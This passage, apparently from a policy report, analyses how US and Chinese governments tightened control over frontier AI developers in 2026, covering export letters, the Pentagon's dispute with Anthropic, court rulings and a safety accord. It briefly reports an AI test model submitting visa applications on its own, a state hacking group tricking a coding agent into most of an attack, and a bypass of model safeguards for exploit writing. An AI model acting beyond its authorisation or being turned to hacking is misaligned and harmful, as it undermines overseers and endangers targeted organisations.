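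The government was evidently willing to let both companies keep releasing models, and the quick registrations suggest that the process was not much of an obstacle. For now this is oversight, because officials learn what is leaving the country but grant the licences automatically. It could become a veto if they ended automatic approval for the most capable models. Some Chinese lawyers have already suggested something similar. At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of China's highest court, participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models.

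Officials may have chosen the milder version because foreign customers are good for Chinese companies and for China's influence. The developers may also have argued for it at the meetings. The draft lets the developers keep their online business abroad, so they had little to lose from accepting it. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

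The Cyberspace Administration is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, citing the American site Gizmodo. The regulator reportedly summoned the heads of several leading labs but focused on these two.

The inquiry followed a 154-page report in which Anthropic accused the two companies of feeding users' conversations with the companies' own models into Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It said the prompts contained names, email addresses and corporate information from hundreds of users.

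The regulator is reportedly concerned that the companies exposed confidential data to a foreign model. This is compatible with the commerce ministry's defence of distillation, because a government can approve of learning from an American model but object to sending it Chinese users' private data. If the report is accurate, the government is less likely to have been closely directing the companies' use of Claude, and an American company's accusation led directly to closer Chinese oversight of the developers it accused. But the report is second-hand, and no penalty or changed decision has followed that would show how much power the regulator used.

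### How much independence is left

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and paid for its early work with money from his hedge fund. Moonshot and MiniMax also began as private start-ups, while Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models from their large existing businesses. A company with that kind of income doesn't need government subsidies to survive, which limits how dependent on the state it can become. Private ownership offers weaker protection against the measures of 2026, because even a founder who owns the whole company may still need permission to travel to a conference.

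Open releases are better evidence of independence. Once people abroad have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the Chinese government can take it back. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released models this way, and a government that wanted to keep all of its best AI secret would be unlikely to have allowed it. But officials may approve of open releases because they spread Chinese technology and weaken American competitors. A release that went ahead even though officials disliked it would be much stronger evidence of a developer's independence.

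The developers' use of American tools suggests they have some room for commercial judgement. The American agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its software. The company seems to have chosen what worked best, even while officials were promoting technological self-reliance.

Foreign shareholders could also be a counterweight to the state. Alibaba has shares listed in New York. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which opened them to international investors and required them to publish accounts. But Hong Kong is part of China, and since 2023 mainland companies have had to file with China's securities regulator before listing there or abroad. They therefore need the state's cooperation to raise money this way.

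### Military use

The evidence that China's armed forces want to use these models is fairly good. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that it had found about a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies referred to DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. However, tenders show only what the military wants to buy, and the vehicle may never enter service.

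The evidence that developers knowingly help the military is weaker. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and had provided services to military research institutes. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and the defence industry, but Reuters could not verify those records. BIS made a similar accusation against Zhipu when it put the company on the Entity List, but it did not publish its evidence, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

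Because anyone can download an open model, a military laboratory can use one without asking or telling its developer. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model without the company's permission. Mentions of DeepSeek in military papers are poor evidence that the Chinese government controls DeepSeek, just as the Llama tool is poor evidence that it controls Meta.

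Chinese officials have proposed banning the export of AI agents that serve national defence, which suggests that they expect such agents to be worth protecting. The proposal doesn't show which companies make these agents, or whether those companies had a choice. Better evidence of the state's hold on a developer would be a contract with the armed forces, a model built for them, or engineers sent to work with them.

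## Has rivalry with China brought American developers under closer government control?

In 2026 the US government shut Anthropic out of military work, used export law to cut off access to two of its models, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. It did this without a new statute or buying shares in either company. As in China, officials mostly gained ways to stop developers from doing things. But they relied on requests or on older laws written for other purposes, and the companies could refuse or go to court. The role of rivalry with China is less clear, because the two biggest interventions began with a contract dispute and a fear of hacking.

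| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis | Step on the scale | Decision it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Threat of command, then exclusion | None at Anthropic, which kept its terms |
| 5 May | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary agreements | Oversight | None known |
| 2 June | Order on access to models before release | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Oversight | None by itself |
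| 12 to 30 June | Export licence requirement for two Anthropic models | Export control law | Veto | Anthropic switched both models off |
| 26 June to 8 July | Request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None identified | Veto in practice | OpenAI began with selected customers |
| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Self-regulation, perhaps oversight later | None known |
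| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | Oversight | None known |

### Military contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) described more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept had obtained about these deals by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Tools based on the prototypes now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information, and the records, though heavily redacted, show that the Pentagon expected the companies to help shape how the armed forces use AI.

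These are close working relationships, but the sums are too small to make a large developer dependent on the state. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of sales for a company with annual sales of $10 billion.

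The Pentagon has more leverage through a developer's other customers. Many large companies sell to the armed forces and may drop an AI supplier to protect that business. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

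The government could also seek influence by taking shares, as it did when it converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 per cent. In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that Pentagon leaders were thinking about taking stakes in defence contractors. Officials have less to offer the leading AI developers in exchange for shares. Intel needed public money for its factories, but these developers have been able to raise very large sums from private investors.

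### The dispute over permitted uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, while Anthropic's limits on military use were in force. In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop all of the limits. It agreed to drop most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

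On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits on use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

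Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Forcing a company to supply a product on the government's terms would be command, the top of the scale. Hegseth threatened this but did not do it. Dropping a supplier is much less drastic, since any customer can do that. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic went well beyond a customer's rights, because it would have punished Anthropic in markets where the Pentagon was not a buyer.

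Hegseth instead saw Anthropic as holding a veto over the Pentagon. At the February meeting, he told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". A supplier that forbids certain uses does have some power over its customer, but Anthropic had little, because its limits existed only in contracts. It could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

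### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising the government's views on military AI. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Before the ruling, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Just after the blacklisting, Pentagon officials were still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company that they were "very close". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

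The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Under that law, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this covers a company with good intentions. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

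The majority also relied on an incident that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described in a memo. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

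Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Katsas's explanation may matter more for other developers, because if refusing a term is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can use the threat of that label against any company it negotiates with. Judge Karen Henderson made this objection in dissent, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

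For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

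The pressure failed with Anthropic, which kept its two limits throughout, but it may have worked better on other companies. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note. OpenAI might have signed anyway, though, since Hegseth had already said that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns.

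### Testing before release

On 5 May, while that dispute was in the courts, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, officials may test models before and after release. A developer may give them a version with reduced or no safeguards, so that they can find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Staff from across the government can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place on classified systems.

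CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily, under agreements that let officials learn a great deal about a model but leave any improvements to the developer.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April had alarmed officials because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. Developers would also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early.

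An earlier draft of the executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) explains that Trump had called off the release of another version more than a week before, and that the order he signed did not compel companies to share anything. Little else may have changed. An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models, but the Commerce Department required a licence for two new models ten days later.

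### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters are normally private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly to stop chip companies from selling to particular customers in China, often before it publishes a general rule.

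In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreign staff at its US offices. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen, permanent resident or refugee. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method could let someone get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

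The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning came from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm this when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is the letter's most direct link to foreign rivalry.

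Export law usually applies when an item leaves the country or when controlled know-how reaches a foreigner. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department treated this access as a "release" of controlled technology. On this reasoning, a Canadian lawyer in Toronto who typed a question into Fable 5 received an export. If the lawyer did the same on a visit to New York, that would be a deemed export, even though nothing had left the country.

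Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice because it would have needed to know every user's immigration status. It therefore switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans, although the licensing rule was for foreigners. It isn't clear whether Lutnick expected this.

### Lawyers' doubts

Mayer Brown's lawyers questioned nearly every step of the legal argument. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. The Biden administration's abandoned "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 covered a model's weights, the numbers a developer could copy and send abroad, but BIS had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

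The claim that access is an export looks even weaker. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still has them on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS doesn't have that power now, though legislators sometimes propose a law just to settle a doubt.

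The geographical scope was also new. The military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close allies. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described the use of export law as unprecedented. Mayer Brown still accepted that there was public evidence of a real danger, given the models' reported capabilities.

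Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing among other things that the government had no statutory authority to issue it. Because the government withdrew the order within weeks, a court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. The Commerce Department's reading of the law would then remain untested, and the department could use it again for the next model.

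The procedure was also quick and closed. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't need their approval and that no such review took place. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a developer's main products on its own, through an unpublished letter.

### How the government withdrew the order

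On 26 June, Lutnick loosened the restriction in a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, government approval determined which organisations could use Anthropic's best model for cybersecurity.

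Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. S&P Global called this a partial reversal when it reported on Kessler's testimony in July, so some conditions may have remained.

The episode is the strongest American example of a veto, even though it lasted only 18 days. Officials made Anthropic withdraw released products, approved a list of early customers, and let the products return only after Anthropic had changed them. Anthropic would otherwise have made each of these decisions itself.

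Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected to how officials had used this power.

In June, BIS was tightening its hold on an American developer while it had stopped blacklisting foreign organisations. At the time of Kessler's testimony, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites.

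### OpenAI's staged release

On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, that officials had asked for the limit, and that it had told them who the customers were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

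OpenAI appears to have received no order, so formally it limited the release by choice. But Altman said publicly what the company would otherwise have done, which is unusually good evidence that officials changed its decision. Their request delayed general access by about two weeks and meant the government knew the name of every early customer.

OpenAI's leaders may have agreed to the request because they thought the officials were right about the danger, wanted the government's goodwill, or feared a letter like the one Anthropic had received two weeks earlier. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, which fits any of these explanations.

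### How voluntary is the framework?

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the framework, the June letter and the OpenAI request together amount to a licensing system. It says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it, although Congress never gave them that authority. It warns that a president could use such a system to reward friends, for example by giving only one political party a new model before an election.

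It opposes the administration, but officials have supported part of its case. In the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers now know BIS can restrict who gets their models if they ignore the procedure in the June order. In an interview after joining Trump's AI task force, Michael went further and vowed to use export controls and other executive powers to check AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

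A developer that hears this has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. But calling the result a licensing system overstates it somewhat. A company that goes ahead without a required licence breaks the law, whereas a developer that skips the framework risks only a letter, which has a doubtful legal basis and could be fought in court. The think tank also relies largely on two cases from a single month, both involving models with strong hacking abilities. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

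In some ways, though, an informal veto gives a developer less protection than a licence would. Licensing laws normally include published criteria and a right of appeal. OpenAI had neither, and a court has very little to review when a request is informal. In early December, The New York Times reported another request, in which the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

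### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. He signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he and six executives signed a voluntary safety agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

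Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signers committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the six signers. The other two were probably Anthropic and Nvidia, which it also lists at the meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026) reports that other chief executives, including those of Microsoft and Amazon, came but did not sign.

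Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly proposed the agreement to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). If so, this is a good example of a company inviting state involvement, because the government adopted a text that an executive had written. His role would also help explain why the terms leave most of the checking to auditors and company boards, so that the signers gave up little to officials.

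The agreement could still become stronger. Trump has called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. A company that has publicly promised external audits would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. On the day of the signing, however, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

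### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton is the chair, and Michael is a vice chair. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who joined the administration in 2025 to run its personnel office, also helps to lead the task force.

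The choice of leaders gives the security establishment a large role. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael wrote the memorandum the Pentagon used to justify blacklisting Anthropic. The other two come from civilian agencies, one of which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

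The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system for developers to report incidents. The president's science advisers will write a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

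The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. Nothing reported about the charter suggests that the Force itself can give companies orders. Its influence comes from the powers its members have in their other jobs. Developers have more reason to comply with a request for information from Michael because the Pentagon can exclude a supplier and he has said publicly that the government would use export controls against developers that don't cooperate.

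### What the government has not done

The government has not nationalised a frontier developer, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress has not passed a statute requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. Members have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. At the July hearing, members of both parties criticised BIS for making policy through private letters or questioned its approach to enforcement.

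Some legislators want to reduce the government's leverage. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill, pending in July, that would bar the Pentagon from declaring an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would amend the law that Lin applied in San Francisco. Unless it also changed the 2018 law, the Pentagon could keep using the broader power that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

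Developers can also refuse the government's terms, although refusing can be expensive. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its military business and won one of its two lawsuits. The government was still discussing sensitive work with the company in August, when Lin noted talks about using Mythos. This suggests that a government with few suppliers of the best models can't easily do without one of them, even one it has called a national security risk.

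Microsoft and Amazon faced no known penalty for staying out of the Accord. But Microsoft had agreed in May to let government testers examine its models, so it was still subject to official oversight after refusing to sign in September.

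## How much of the change did outside pressure cause?

During 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing gained new ways to restrict AI developers, while each country tried hard to stay ahead of the other. Outside pressure caused a measure if officials would not have taken it, or would have taken a much milder one, without foreign restrictions or rivals. By that standard, outside pressure explains some of the Chinese measures fairly well, but most of the American ones have better explanations.

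### How far the sanctions studies apply

Many of the sanctioned Russian firms in Nigmatulina's data sold to the state before the sanctions. A government that rescues an old supplier may act differently toward a company like DeepSeek, which began with money from a hedge fund. The Russian results fit Zhipu better, because state funds had invested in it before the US government listed it.

AI developers also lose different things when a foreign government cuts them off, such as advanced chips, which China can't replace by spending more money, at least not quickly. The nearest Russian parallel may therefore be the import bans of 2022, after which the affected firms sold less to the state. A chip shortage could still increase state control, but the studies of sanctioned firms didn't test this.

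Economists counted the employees of sanctioned firms, but not how many were allowed to leave the country. Their methods would have missed China's travel controls, which were among its most important measures of 2026 because AI developers depend on a few scarce researchers.

Developers also risk losing foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two best models in June, without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open models in reserve. If customers take that advice, state control will cost American developers sales abroad, giving them a reason to resist it.

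The studies are least useful for understanding American developers, which mainly face foreign competition rather than sanctions. Even for Chinese developers, they help explain state support, not state control.

### Models that can break into computers

By June 2026 American officials had reason to be alarmed, even without a foreign rival such as China, that criminals might get hold of AI models that were getting better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested public AI models on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. Anthropic then reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

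This explanation overlaps with rivalry, however, because American officials who feared AI hacking had a recent Chinese example in mind. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Hacking ability explains the Chinese measures less well. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code. The best closed models managed it on about 20. Yet Chinese officials had begun controlling the travel of AI staff months before K3 came out. If officials in both countries responded only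 to hacking ability, we would expect China to have restricted its developers less than the United States did, or at least later.

Some of American officials' worries have nothing to do with foreigners. Stan reports that the first case before the Super Intelligence Force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force also wants developers to report breaches, hacks and ways around a model's safeguards. A government might want those reports even without a foreign rival.

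### Domestic politics and the companies' own aims

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over a contract dispute about who decides how the armed forces may use Claude. The dispute was domestic, although military competition with China may have made the Pentagon more eager for unrestricted AI.

The quarrel may also have influenced the export control order in June, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The government had given no public reason for restricting only Anthropic's models, and Just Security noted speculation that it was singling the company out. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon and was not in a dispute with it. The quarrel may help explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

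Some proposals for much greater state involvement had domestic aims. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one on 5 June, and by late June Trump was exploring it. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that his stated aim was to make the American people rich. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) lists the usual arguments for government control as safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth. Only the security argument has much to do with foreign rivals, and it also covers criminals and accidents.

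Companies' search for money and influence explains a good deal of state support. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI chose to sign Pentagon contracts, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the safety accord that Trump signed. That motive explains much less about vetoes, because a company that wants a government contract doesn't usually want officials to delay its products. A contract can still expose a company to pressure later, as happened to Anthropic.

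### Party-state capitalism in China

The Chinese state was tightening its hold on private firms long before the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) argue that since the late 2000s the Communist Party has put its own political survival ahead of growth and extended its monitoring to firms it doesn't own. They call this system party-state capitalism. Under the older state capitalism, the government owned companies in strategic industries and used them mainly to create wealth, while private firms were fairly free to pursue profit.

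The Chinese Communist Party reported that 1.88 million non-state firms, more than 73 per cent of the total, had party cells by the end of 2017. In 2018 the securities regulator required party units in companies listed on mainland exchanges. The Party began exploring golden shares in media and technology companies in 2013. In 2016 the *People's Daily*, a state newspaper, bought 1 per cent of a Beijing internet company and put a director on its board who could veto content. In November 2020 officials blocked the $39 billion share sale of Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay.

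Chinese laws passed between 2014 and 2021 required companies to help with counter-espionage, intelligence work and data security. Some of these laws could support the 2026 measures. For example, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids Chinese organisations from giving critical data to foreign countries. Regulators could use it against DeepSeek and Moonshot if the two companies did send their users' prompts to Claude.

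Both domestic problems and foreign events helped to cause this trend. Pearson and colleagues point to problems inside China, such as the debt that built up after the 2008 financial crisis, corruption, and the stock market crash of 2015. They also point to uprisings abroad and to Edward Snowden's disclosure that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. The disclosure strengthened the case in China against relying on foreign technology. Another law, from 2021, forbids organisations to help carry out foreign sanctions against China, and it would have had little purpose without such sanctions.

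State control also leads to outside pressure. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash*, argue that changes in China's economy helped to bring about its conflict with the United States and other rich countries. They describe a security dilemma, in which measures that one country takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Zhipu's ties to the state may have led the United States to list it in January 2025, and the listing may then have strengthened those ties. A study that starts with the listing would miss any effect that the earlier ties had on it.

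The theory fits how Chinese officials behaved in 2026, but that isn't strong evidence for an explanation specific to China. Pearson and colleagues argue that the Party now seems to value control more than ownership, and most of the new measures gave officials a veto without giving them shares. But American officials also gained vetoes without buying shares, and they have no party cells in firms. Pearson and colleagues also concede that it is hard to tell how much party cells change firms' decisions.

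### Timing and exposure

If outside pressure caused a measure, the pressure should have come first, and ideally not long before. China's travel controls began more than three years after the American chip controls, but only weeks or months after Meta bought Manus, a purchase that reportedly worried officials. This timing suggests that the purchase, rather than the chip controls, led to the travel controls. The purchase still counts as outside pressure, because a foreign rival buying up start-ups and their staff is a form of competition.

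In the United States, the timing is mostly evidence against rivalry with China as the cause of tighter state control. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Chinese competition suddenly and publicly visible. Yet in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's export rule for AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. Controls on American developers did not tighten until 2026, and the strongest ones came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

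Rivalry can even be an argument for less control. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, so it can oppose a slowdown in AI development as dangerous. Rivalry may have delayed American controls in 2025 and then helped to justify them in 2026, so its overall effect is hard to estimate.

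If outside pressure is the main cause, developers under more pressure should also face more control. Among Chinese developers, this pattern is weak. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but reports of required travel approval name Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the data inquiry focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba's staff already needed travel approval when the Pentagon put the company on its own list in June 2026. However, all these companies face the chip controls, so there is little difference in pressure to compare.

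Whether the American companies most exposed to Chinese competition faced the most state intervention depends on how one measures exposure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Meta and other American companies pioneered open models but that Chinese companies now lead the field. Meta has therefore lost an unusual amount of ground to Chinese rivals, yet officials are not known to have blocked any of its releases. If the measure is distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI look more exposed, because Chinese developers allegedly copied their models. These two companies did face the strongest interventions, but officials' reported concern in June was hacking rather than copying. When security agencies responded to distillation in September, they advised the companies but did not restrict them.

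### What officials said, and whom the rules covered

Official explanations are useful but not very reliable. The June letter to Anthropic cited the risk from foreign military intelligence users, but American officials have an incentive to invoke rivals such as China, because that makes a restriction easier to defend in court and in Congress. The Chinese commerce ministry, which has an incentive to play down rivalry, said its proposed AI export controls targeted no particular country.

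The people a measure covers can be better evidence. The June letter covered Canadians and Britons, which would have been unnecessary if its only concern were China. Hacking alone doesn't explain its scope either, because it left out Americans, and an American criminal could have used the same trick to get past the safeguards. The likely reason is that officials were using export law, which deals with foreigners. The letter's wording may therefore reflect the legal powers they had available more than what they feared.

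### Mistral

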